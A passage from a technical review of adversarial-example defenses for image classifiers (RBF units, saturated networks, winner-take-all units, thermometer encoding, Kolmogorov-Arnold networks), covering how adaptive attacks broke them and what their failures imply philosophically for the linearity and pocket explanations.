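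The collapse is also less likely when training starts from a network that is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained Swin transformer on new datasets. Plain FGSM was stable at 4/255 and 8/255, where its robust accuracy averaged 0.4 and 1.4 points lower, respectively, than that of seven-step PGD. It took a quarter of the time. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday object photographs, adding a random start or GradAlign brought no clear benefit. Full fine-tuning with FGSM collapsed at 16/255, but training only the final layer remained stable even at 32/255.

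Zhao and Bagchi suggested that training fewer weights keeps the network out of the degenerate minimum by limiting how far its features can change. This is consistent with both newer accounts, since frozen layers can't drift or develop a new pathway for a trigger. The comparison with training from scratch is imperfect, because the network that collapsed at 8/255 in their experiments was a ResNet-50, not a Swin transformer.

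## Radial basis function units

Adversarial training changes the examples a network learns from but keeps its nearly linear units. The linearity explanation also suggested replacing those units. The main candidate was the radial basis function (RBF) unit, which responds only to inputs near a stored center.

### A response that fades with distance

Suppose an input has a single value x. A linear unit with a logistic output might compute 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 1))), and an RBF unit centered at 2 might compute e^(−(x − 2)²).

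| x | Linear unit with logistic output | RBF unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.99995 | 0.0000001 |

The first curve keeps rising from left to right, while the second is a bell that peaks at 2. If all the training examples of a class lie near 2, an input of 6 is unlike any of them, yet the linear unit gives it higher confidence than a typical example.

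Goodfellow and colleagues described the choice between linear and RBF units as a trade-off between recall and precision. A linear unit responds to most members of its class but also responds strongly to unfamiliar inputs. An RBF unit rarely responds to inputs outside its class, but it misses many members of the class because, for example, a digit shifted by a few pixels can be far from the unit's center.

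### What "immune" meant in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an RBF network with no hidden layers, using FGSM on MNIST with a perturbation size of 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They did not report its error rate on clean digits, so it is unclear how many of the errors the attack caused.

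"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they are fooled. This helps only if the system may abstain, because a system that has to name a digit would still be wrong more than half the time on adversarial examples. Refusing to answer below 10% confidence would avoid most of those mistakes, but the system would also refuse some clean digits.

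Geometry also limits the benefit of an RBF network that cannot abstain. If each class has one center and all the units have the same shape and width, the largest response comes from the nearest center. The boundary between two classes is then flat, as in the nearest-centroid classifier, and only the confidence is nonlinear.

In the other 2014 test of confidence, the RBF network made no errors on the Gaussian noise images, while the maxout network had an error rate of 98.35%. Part of the gap came from the maxout network's softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to one. Replacing it with ten independent sigmoid outputs lowered the error rate to 68%.

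Random noise is a weak test, however. Goodfellow and colleagues trained another maxout network to make no errors on noise images, but a single gradient step from such an image could still fool it.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports experiments with deeper models, including deep RBF networks, but every model that resisted attack had a high error rate on the training set. RBF units are hard to train by gradient descent because their response is nearly flat far from the center. At a distance d, the response e^(−d²) has a slope of magnitude 2d·e^(−d²), which is 0.74 at a distance of 1 but only 0.0007 at a distance of 3. A unit that starts far from the data therefore has a gradient near zero, and training barely moves it.

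### Distances with a rejection threshold

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided much of this difficulty by using RBF units only in the output layer of a convolutional network. LeNet-5, a digit recognizer from 1998, had a similar output layer, but softmax outputs later became standard. For an image x with features f(x), the output for class k is a distance,

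d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀf(x) + b_k‖ₚᵖ,

where training sets A_k and b_k, and p is 1 or 2. The class with the smallest distance wins. The loss, borrowed from metric learning (methods that learn a useful measure of distance), is

d_y(x) + Σ max(0, λ − d_j(x)), summed over the wrong classes j.

The first term reduces the distance to the correct class y, and the second raises the distances to the other classes to at least λ. Neither contains an exponential, so the training signal does not fade when an image is far from its class. The best versions classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same network with a softmax.

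Habib Zadeh and colleagues let the network abstain by rejecting any image whose smallest distance exceeded a threshold. They chose thresholds that lowered accuracy on clean images to 98% or 95%. They then attacked 100 digits with a software package's default settings, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. Some of the networks had trained on images with added Gaussian noise.

| Network | Wrong labels reached by FGSM (of 9) | Wrong labels reached by an iterative version (of 9) | Average distortion under L-BFGS |
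|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.049 |
| Softmax, noise in training | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.075 |
| RBF, 98% threshold | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.072 |
| RBF, 98% threshold, noise in training | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.116 |
| RBF, 95% threshold | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.063 |
| RBF, 95% threshold, noise in training | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.108 |

The iterative attack reached only about one of the nine wrong labels even on the undefended softmax network, so the default settings were too weak to show much. L-BFGS, a more informative test, needed about one and a half times as much distortion against the RBF networks with the 98% threshold as against the corresponding softmax networks. The altered digits often resembled the target digit, and some might have fooled a person.

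A stricter threshold cannot reduce the size of the smallest successful change, yet the average distortion was lower at 95% than at 98%. Either the attack did not find the smallest changes, or the averages left out the hardest cases, where the attack failed. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also did not describe an attack designed to account for the threshold.

The transfer results fit the linearity view somewhat better. FGSM examples made for the softmax network fooled its noise-trained counterpart 39.4% of the time. They fooled, 23.8% of the time, the RBF network with the 98% threshold, which rejected another 34.4% of them. But even two RBF networks that differed only in their random starting weights could have different adversarial examples.

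### De Alfaro's infinity-norm units

De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, called the paper "essentially a long answer" to the 2014 conjectures. It uses RBF-like units, called RBFI units, in every layer. An RBFI unit computes

exp(−max over i of (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

where w is the center and each uᵢ ≥ 0 sets how much input i matters. The "I" stands for the infinity norm, because only the largest scaled difference counts. The unit works like a logical AND, since its output is near 1 only if every important input is close to its stored value. De Alfaro also used an OR version, which outputs one minus this value.

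De Alfaro defined a unit's sensitivity as the largest change in its output, per unit of ε, when every input may change by a very small amount ε. For an active ReLU unit, the 2014 dot-product argument gives a sensitivity of

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|.

For n inputs whose weights have an average size m, this is m·n.

For an RBFI unit, let t be the largest scaled difference uᵢ|xᵢ − wᵢ|. Changing every input by at most ε changes each scaled difference by at most uᵢε, so t changes by at most u_max·ε, where u_max is the largest scaling factor. The output is e^(−t²), which is steepest at t = 1/√2, with a slope of √(2/e), or about 0.86. The sensitivity is therefore at most

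√(2/e)·u_max,

however many inputs there are. The paper's own formula is the square of this, apparently by mistake, because its figures for whole networks match the version here. For an ordinary RBF unit with Euclidean distance, the sensitivity is √(2/e)·‖u‖₂. If the weights and scaling factors keep the same average size, four times as many pixels makes a ReLU unit four times as sensitive and an ordinary RBF unit twice as sensitive, but leaves an RBFI unit unchanged.

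This bound does not guarantee a robust network. With a u_max of 3, as in the main experiments, a budget of 0.3 still allows one unit's output to change by up to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. De Alfaro acknowledged that the bounds for whole networks do not accurately describe their vulnerability. Penalizing the bound during training reduced it from about 275,000 to a few hundred in ReLU networks, but FGSM still easily fooled these networks.

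### Training with pseudogradients

RBFI networks also have flat responses, so de Alfaro trained them with pseudogradients. The network computes its output as usual, but de Alfaro replaced two derivatives used to calculate the weight updates. The first is the derivative of e^(−z), where z is the squared scaled distance. Its true value is −e^(−z), and the replacement is −1/√(1 + z). At z = 9, the true derivative has a magnitude of about 0.0001, and the replacement has a magnitude of about 0.32. The second is the derivative of a maximum, which is zero for every input except the largest. De Alfaro used e^(zᵢ − z_max) instead, so inputs close to the largest also receive a training signal.

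For one four-layer network, this raised clean accuracy on MNIST from 86.4% to 96.8%. Ordinary RBF units were harder to train, even with pseudogradients. The table compares four-layer networks trained only on clean digits and tested with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Units | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.6% | 2.0% | 0.06% | 67.4% | 79.4% |
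| Sigmoid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 38.8% | 56.6% |
| RBFI | 97.0% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.2% |

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

The PGD column is weak evidence. Almost every digit had an adversarial example within the range of changes that PGD and iterative FGSM both searched, yet the ReLU network kept 67.4% accuracy under PGD. De Alfaro explained that this version of PGD concentrated on the pixels with the largest gradients, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the full amount. ReLU networks trained on these PGD examples also did poorly against FGSM, although Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST under a multi-step attack with the same budget.

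Iterative FGSM could clearly defeat ReLU networks, but it needs a useful gradient. The true derivative of an RBFI unit in the first layer depends on a single pixel and almost vanishes far from the center. De Alfaro suggested that the gradient near ordinary images reveals little about where adversarial examples lie, and that noise was a better attack than either form of FGSM. If noise was the better attack, that would be a sign of gradient masking, although noise did less damage than FGSM at the budget in the table.

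An adaptive attacker could use the pseudogradients, much as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation replaces an unhelpful derivative with a smooth one. In describing the attacks, De Alfaro does not specify which kind of gradient they used. Some of the robustness may still be real, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and a change of 0.3 cannot turn one into the other. De Alfaro chose the limit of 3 on the scaling factors with this in mind, so the result may not hold for photographs. No independent test of either 2018 design seems to have settled the question.

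Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, used RBF networks to detect adversarial examples from a classifier's internal features. They found that flat RBF responses can stall an attack. They also noted that an attack that doesn't account for the detector may end in a rejected region, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Their own attack lowered the correct class's score and raised the score of another class, excluding rejection.

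When they attacked an older detector with RBF responses of the form e^(−γd²), the search often got stuck in rejected regions where the gradient was close to zero. They avoided this by computing gradients on a copy of the detector with a smaller γ. At a distance of 5, for example, the slope is about 10⁻¹⁰ when γ is 1 but 0.08 when γ is 0.01. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the RBF detectors made the system more robust than the undefended classifier, but accuracy still fell as the allowed change to the images grew. The accuracy figures count rejected adversarial images as correct, and the detectors also rejected 10% of clean images.

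### RBF layers in convolutional networks

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, put RBF units at the start of a convolutional network. Each unit compares a 3-by-3-pixel patch with a stored template. A second layer rebuilds the patch as a weighted mix of templates, with some random noise, before an ordinary network classifies the image. Because the RBF layer was hard to train together with the classifier, they set the templates separately by clustering patches of clean images.

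An adaptive attack that combined Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation with Expectation over Transformation reduced the network's accuracy on MNIST to 39.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.3 when the network had trained only on clean images. Accuracy under the attack was 88.4% when the training images also contained random and adversarial noise. The 88.4% figure therefore greatly overstates the robustness that the RBF layer provided alone.

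On CIFAR-10 at 0.031, the noise-trained version kept 49.8% accuracy under the adaptive attack but only 46.2% under a Carlini-Wagner attack that ignored the randomness, so the adaptive attack was evidently not the strongest possible. Switching off the random noise at test time lowered accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack to 20.9%, so more than half of the measured robustness depended on the noise.

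### Recent tests and guarantees

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) tested a shallow RBF network with AutoAttack in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. The network correctly classified 92.2% of clean MNIST digits and 61.9% under attack with an L2 budget of 1. That budget is small compared with the 2014 FGSM attack, which could make changes with an L2 norm of 7.

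They also proved robustness bounds for RBF networks with restricted weights. In a simple case, each unit responds with e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance to its center, and each class score is a weighted average of the responses. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, every d changes by at most r, so each response changes by at most a factor of e^(r/σ). The ratio between two class scores can therefore change by at most e^(2r/σ). If the correct class scores q times as high as its nearest rival, no change shorter than

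(σ/2)·ln q

can flip the label. When σ is 1 and q is 20, this guarantees a radius of 1.5. In practice the guarantees were weak. A related network that Saralajew and colleagues trained for robustness kept 62.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but had a certified accuracy of only 15.2% at a radius of 1.

The old training problem also remained. When Saralajew and colleagues put exponential units on top of a deep network, training was unreliable, and the units sometimes became so narrow that they learned nothing.

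*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports a more favorable result for distance-based outputs without exponentials. It compares a ResNet-34 with a version whose linear output layer is replaced by one that picks the class with the nearest center. Neither network had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a small gradient attack made the linear version's accuracy collapse, while the distance version's accuracy stayed high.

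According to the paper, the same change in the features alters a dot product by a larger percentage than it alters a distance. But the label depends on the difference between two class scores, and choosing the nearest of two centers by Euclidean distance gives a flat boundary, just as a linear layer does. The gain must therefore come from how the two networks learn their features and where they place the boundaries, or from a gradient that is less useful to the attacker. The paper also reports that distance outputs separate the classes less well, and its proposed defense adds them to networks that are already adversarially trained.

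Other recent work also combines distance-based outputs with established defenses. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) pairs learned class centers, or prototypes, with adversarial training, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) pairs them with Lipschitz training.

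## Saturating and discretized units

The linearity view also suggested driving units into the flat parts of their response curves (the two ends of a sigmoid or the zero side of a ReLU), where a small change to a unit's input barely affects its output.

Suppose an attacker can shift the input of a sigmoid unit by 9.8, as in the MNIST example of the dot-product argument. If the unit's input is 2, the shift can move its output from 0.88 to 0.0004. If the input is 30, the output stays within two billionths of 1. But if training raises the input from 2 to 30 simply by multiplying the weights by 15, the attacker's shift also grows, from 9.8 to 147, and the saturated unit is just as easy to flip as before.

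### Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli took the idea from biology. A neuron receives signals through branched fibers called dendrites. Incoming voltages would add up in a passive fiber, but ion channels disrupt this, so only about 10 to 100 inputs can sum linearly. Many parts of the dendrites are also far below or far above the voltage at which they switch. Biological neurons may therefore avoid the long weighted sums that cause adversarial examples according to the linearity view.

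The two lines of defense meet in this work, because Nayebi and Ganguli offered their penalty as a cheaper substitute for Gu and Rigazio's contractive one. They adapted it from a penalty that Rostislav Goroshin and Yann LeCun had designed for autoencoders in 2013:

λ·Σ φ_c(hᵢ), summed over the units of every layer.

Here hᵢ is the input to unit i, and φ_c is the distance from that input to the nearest flat region. For a ReLU, φ_c(h) is max(0, h), so an input of −3 adds nothing and an input of 2 adds 2. A sigmoid is never completely flat, so φ_c is its slope instead.

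They found it essential to raise λ slowly during training, and for the sigmoid network they raised it from 0 to 1.74 in steps of 0.001. This fits the earlier chain-rule argument, since a network saturated from the start would receive almost no training signal. The table gives their MNIST results, with FGSM at a budget of 0.25.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
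| Sigmoid, fully connected | Ordinary | 97.6% | 0% |
| | FGSM examples | 92.27% | 81.71% |
| | Saturation penalty | 97.01% | 94.43% |
| ReLU, fully connected | Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.41% |
| | FGSM examples | 92.29% | 91.04% |
| | Saturation penalty | 95.24% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 99.35% | 5.62% |
| | FGSM examples | 99.32% | 83.83% |
| | Saturation penalty | 99.33% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks were trained without adversarial examples, yet they outperformed the adversarially trained ones in every case. L-BFGS usually fooled the ordinary sigmoid network within one or two steps, but it failed against the saturated one after 1,000 steps for most pairs of starting and target digits. In the most extreme case, gradient descent failed after 30 million steps.

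Nayebi and Ganguli took the failure of these attacks as evidence of robustness. But the attacks could change the input by any amount, so their failure suggests gradient masking more than robustness.

The paper also offers two explanations for the robustness. The first comes from testing the networks along a straight line between images of two different digits. The saturated network's output stayed constant for long stretches and then switched abruptly. At the switch, it was sensitive to only one direction in input space, while the ordinary network was sensitive to several. But an attacker needs only one direction, and a line between two real digits shows little about the shortest path to the decision boundary.

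The second explanation concerns the weights, most of which were close to zero while a few were very large. Nayebi and Ganguli considered a linear classifier with two perpendicular weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and an image identical to w₁. FGSM changes the label only if

ε > ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁.

In simulations, the ratio of this threshold to the average size of the image's entries rose by almost 40% when the weights were drawn from a distribution with more extreme values. However, the ratio is already about 1.1 with normally distributed weights. The classifier in the example was never vulnerable to small changes, because the image matches the weights perfectly.

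### Brendel and Bethge's reply

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, traced the robustness of saturated networks to rounding errors. They trained such networks themselves and measured the input gradient of the sigmoid version. More than 98% of its elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged and this was scored as a successful defense.

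For example, when a sigmoid unit receives an input of 40, its output differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A computer stores the output as exactly 1, so the slope, computed as the output times one minus the output, becomes exactly 0. If the attacker first multiplies the input by 0.1, a factor called the gain, the output is 0.98 and the slope formula gives 0.018.

Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient on a lower-gain copy of the network and used that gradient for an ordinary FGSM step against the original. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the inputs to the softmax instead, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against defensive distillation.

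| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with the stabilized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Saturated ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Saturation had provided no measurable protection, since an unsaturated sigmoid network kept 2.5% accuracy under ordinary FGSM. A single step was enough to fool the saturated network, so the gradient of its less saturated copy still worked against it. Saturation had hidden the direction to the decision boundary, but the boundary was still within the attack's reach.

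Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code and acknowledged that their networks might differ from Nayebi and Ganguli's. They also attacked only fully connected networks, so they did not test the convolutional network's 98.45% result. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the original robustness was more than a numerical effect.

### Dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, followed the linearity view in a different direction and made the response steeper instead of flatter. Their MNIST network learns 2,000 patterns and compares each one with the image by a dot product. A match of strength s contributes to the decision through the function

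F(s) = sⁿ if s is positive, and 0 otherwise.

When n is 2, the network is equivalent to one with ReLUs. Suppose two patterns match an image with strengths of 10 and 8. The stronger match counts 1.6 times as much as the weaker one when n is 2, but about 800 times as much when n is 30. With a large n, the best match dominates, and the learned patterns resemble whole digits rather than strokes that several digits share.

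To test transfer, Krotov and Hopfield followed the gradient of one network until the image was one step past its decision boundary. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the examples made for the networks with n = 2 and n = 3. Its error rate on clean digits was 1.8%, compared with about 1.5% for those two. The transfer test is mild, because there is little reason to expect an image barely past one network's boundary to be past another's.

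An attack on the n = 30 network itself still reached the decision boundary. Krotov and Hopfield argued that this was acceptable because the altered images looked like a blend of two digits, whereas at n = 2 they looked like the original digit with some noise. That would be real robustness, but they judged it from example images and did not report accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. They also tried the steeper response in an ordinary feedforward network. This network did better than one with ReLUs but worse than the full associative memory, so they concluded that a more nonlinear unit was not enough by itself.

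### Bounded ReLUs

A bounded ReLU saturates at both ends. It outputs 0 for negative inputs, returns inputs between 0 and a limit t unchanged, and outputs t for anything larger. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, used it with t = 1 to stop small changes from growing as they pass through the layers. They showed that the output of a layer with n such units can change by at most t·√n, whatever its weights. But this bound is the same for tiny and huge changes to the image, so it does not rule out a tiny change having the largest effect the bound allows.

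On MNIST, under FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.1, bounded units raised a plain convolutional network's accuracy from 73.9% to 87.7%, but lowered the accuracy of a network with a shortcut connection between layers from 61.9% to 58.5%.

The full defense also trained the network on images with Gaussian noise, which accounted for most of the gain in robustness. The smallest FGSM change that fooled the undefended network averaged 0.20 times the length of the image. Noise training raised this to 0.44 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.47 with bounded ones. The bounded version had a steeper loss, with an average gradient length of 0.075, compared with 0.024 for noise training alone and 0.061 for the undefended network.

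Carlini and Wagner broke the full defense with an existing attack. It succeeded every time and needed only slightly larger changes than it would have against an undefended network.

### Winner-take-all units

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient. They wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their activation keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the values are 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10, the layer outputs 0.90, 0.52, 0 and 0. Raising the third value by 0.02 changes the output to 0.90, 0, 0.53 and 0, which abruptly changes the next layer's inputs.

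Xiao and colleagues proved that in wider layers, smaller changes to the input can switch the set of winners. Such jumps surround every image, and the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the loss a short distance away. Training still works because a small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few training images at a time, so the average loss changes smoothly.

The defense's designers expected Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation to fail, since an attacker would have to approximate every layer and the errors would build up. Tramèr and colleagues did not need it. They first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, with adversarial examples turning up apparently by chance. When they plotted the loss, they found plateaus separated by jumps, even for changes of 0.1% of the pixel range. To smooth out the jumps, they estimated the average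 slope around the image at every step from 20,000 random perturbations. After 100 steps, this attack had broken the defense almost completely.

In *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) later used small blocks of competing linear units, with the winner in each block chosen partly at random. They reported state-of-the-art robustness when they combined these units with PGD training. Adversarial training and randomness can both affect such a result, so it does not show how robust the units are by themselves.

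### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 to break the network's linear response to each pixel. The encoding replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of bits, each showing whether the brightness exceeds a certain threshold. With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A pixel of 0.66 exceeds the first six and becomes 1111110000. Adding 8/255, or 0.031, gives 0.691, which has the same code. The same addition would take a pixel of 0.68 past 0.7 and change its seventh bit to 1.

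This encoding gives each bit its own weight, whereas reducing the color depth still gives the network a single number. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for the first six bits and −1 for the last four. Its response is 6 for a pixel of 0.66 but only 3 for a pixel of 0.95, a rise and fall that an ordinary linear unit cannot produce.

The bits have no useful derivative, so Buckman and colleagues built a special attack for them and used it for adversarial training. Their results already showed a sign of gradient masking, since the adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under this white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network.

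Athalye and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, replacing each threshold k/10 in the backward pass with the ramp

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1).

For a pixel of 0.66, the ramps for the first six bits have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0, so the attacker again has a direction to follow. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes another way to make adversarial examples for the same network, using substitute models. For the two discontinuous defenses, the table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy their creators reported with the accuracy that remained after the adaptive attacks, at a budget of about 8/255.

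| Defense | Reported accuracy | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | about 50% | 0.16% |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which used ordinary units, kept 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' tests. Both discontinuous designs therefore made adversarial training less effective by weakening the attack that generated its training examples.

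### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

As far as published tests show, no strongly nonlinear unit had by 2026 given a CIFAR-10 network substantial robustness to a strong adaptive attack without adversarial training. The most recent candidate is the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). In an ordinary layer, each connection multiplies its input by a weight. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve φ, and a unit adds up the results:

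yⱼ = Σ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ).

The response to a pixel can therefore rise and fall, as with thermometer encoding, but smoothly.

Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, suggested that such curves might give a network a lower Lipschitz constant, and concluded that large KANs are much more resilient than conventional networks. Their results support this only on easy data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every convolutional KAN and every conventional network had 0% accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. On MNIST at 32/255, the largest convolutional KAN kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while its conventional counterpart kept 0%.

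The large fully connected KAN tested by Alter and colleagues shows signs of gradient masking. On MNIST it kept 37.8% accuracy under FGSM and 1.6% under PGD, but 0% under an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. Its loss was still rising steadily when the white-box attacks ended, while the loss of other models had leveled off. Alter and colleagues read this as resilience, but a loss that is still rising suggests that the attacks needed more steps.

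Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, tested three newer KAN designs for images. Without a defense, none kept more than 8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. With adversarial training, the best kept about 55%, compared with roughly 74% for the leading conventional network under AutoAttack. The undefended KANs kept 25% to 28% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack, but that attack normally has no fixed budget, so it was probably not working properly and these figures may be too high.

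## Does the failure of a defense refute the explanation behind it?

Most of the defenses built on the pocket view and the linearity view failed against a well-designed attack. It is tempting to conclude that the explanations failed with them. That argument has three premises:

- If the explanation is true, a certain change to the model or its input removes the vulnerability.
- The defense makes that change.
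- The defended model is still vulnerable.

If all three premises are true, the explanation is false, so anyone who wants to keep the explanation has to reject at least one of them.

Versions of this argument are in print. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) objected that local linearity cannot fully account for adversarial examples, partly because less linear classifiers are no more robust. They cited Athalye and colleagues' study of broken defenses as evidence. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosopher's review of the field, concluded that research had overturned nearly every early intuition. Buckner's example, from a journal article on the same subject, was the idea that networks are too sensitive to fine detail, which implies that denoising should stop attacks. Denoising stopped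 some, but attackers then turned to nonsense images and visible patches. Neither is a small change to an image, so the success of these attacks is weak evidence about why small changes work.

### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem questioned this kind of argument early in the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that no experiment can test a hypothesis in isolation. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. But the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles. The experiment showed that the theory or at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not which.

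The error can also be in the measurement. Otto Wiener's optical experiment seemed to refute a hypothesis about polarized light, but Henri Poincaré pointed out that the hypothesis can be kept by changing the assumption about which kind of energy determines the light's intensity.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went further and wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough other beliefs. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argued that Duhem's position does not imply this. Even if a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong, it does not follow that every hypothesis can be saved.

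In 1970, Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, proposed a way to judge such rescues. Scientists protect the central claims of a research program by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around them. Lakatos called an adjustment progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure.

For adversarial defenses, the main auxiliary assumptions are these:

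- The explanation implied that the defense would work, and did not merely suggest trying it.
- Training reached the solution that the designer intended.
- The attack was strong enough to expose any vulnerability that remained.
- The explanation covers the defended system as well as the original one.

The strength of the attack matters mainly when a defense seems to succeed, because a weak attack can make a bad defense look good. Once an attack has produced an image that people still recognize and the model mislabels, anyone can check the result. The guidance on testing from Athalye and colleagues and from Tramèr and colleagues is mostly about whether attacks are strong enough. It helps establish whether a defended model is vulnerable, which is a different question from why the original model was.

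Treating a failed defense as a refutation also assumes that adversarial examples have only one cause. If two separate weaknesses each produce them, a defense can remove one completely and still leave the model easy to fool.

Duhem distinguished experiments that test a theory from those that apply it, such as measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb. Most defenses resemble applications, since their designers used the explanation as a guide to building a robust classifier. Duhem also compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel. Researchers have an advantage over Duhem's physicist because they can often check one assumption separately, for example by computing the gradient on an altered copy of the network.

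### Five failed defenses

The noise and blur tests come closest to a refutation. If adversarial examples lie in small pockets, a small random change should move most of them out. But in Gu and Rigazio's tests, both noise and blurring left a large share of the adversarial digits misclassified. The prediction depends on few other assumptions, because the defense needs no training and the attack wasn't designed to get around it.

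The noise barely affected clean digits. If it had moved the adversarial images from one pocket into another, it should have pushed clean digits into pockets too. The result refutes the claim that the pockets are small, at least for these networks, but it does not address the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder was meant to use that off-manifold claim, but it made the whole system easier to fool. This failure doesn't refute the explanation. The defense also assumed that the autoencoder moves inputs back to the manifold, and that assumption failed. The autoencoder and the classifier also formed a new network, and the explanation doesn't rule out that this network has off-manifold weaknesses of its own.

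Athalye and colleagues ran a better test by searching for adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN can generate, and they found some. If those images are close enough to natural ones, this result refutes the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

Experiments with deep RBF networks did not test the linearity view in 2014, because every deep model that resisted attack also had a high training error. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training RBF units. By Lakatos's standard, this was a promising way to defend the view, since it predicts that better training methods will produce robust networks. De Alfaro's pseudogradients made RBF-like networks trainable on MNIST, but the attacks on them may have been too weak to show whether they were robust, so the prediction is still unresolved.

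Saturated networks at first seemed to confirm the linearity view, but only because the attacks used on them were weak. That apparent confirmation disappeared once Brendel and Bethge computed a usable gradient.

This failure does not refute the view either, because training had satisfied the saturation penalty without making the network harder to push across its decision boundary. It does weaken the case for the proposed remedy. Thermometer encoding weakens that case further, because it did break the linear response to each pixel and still failed without adversarial training. Cases like this support Ilyas and colleagues' limited objection that making a classifier less linear is not enough to make it robust.

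The failure of single-step adversarial training did the most damage to the linearity view. Training reached a degenerate minimum instead of producing a robust network, and the trained network was no longer nearly linear within the perturbation budget, so the explanation no longer described it. These two failed assumptions would normally be good reasons not to blame the explanation for the defense's failure. But the linearity view also suggested that less linear networks would be harder to fool, and these networks lost their robustness as they became less linear.

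The result refutes the idea that nonlinearity protects a network in general, but the 2014 dot-product argument, which is about slope, survives.

### Whether the failures add up

A strong objection to these verdicts is that a long run of failed defenses should count against the explanation behind them, even if no single failure is decisive. If each failure is excused for a different reason, defenses could keep failing without ever casting doubt on the explanation.

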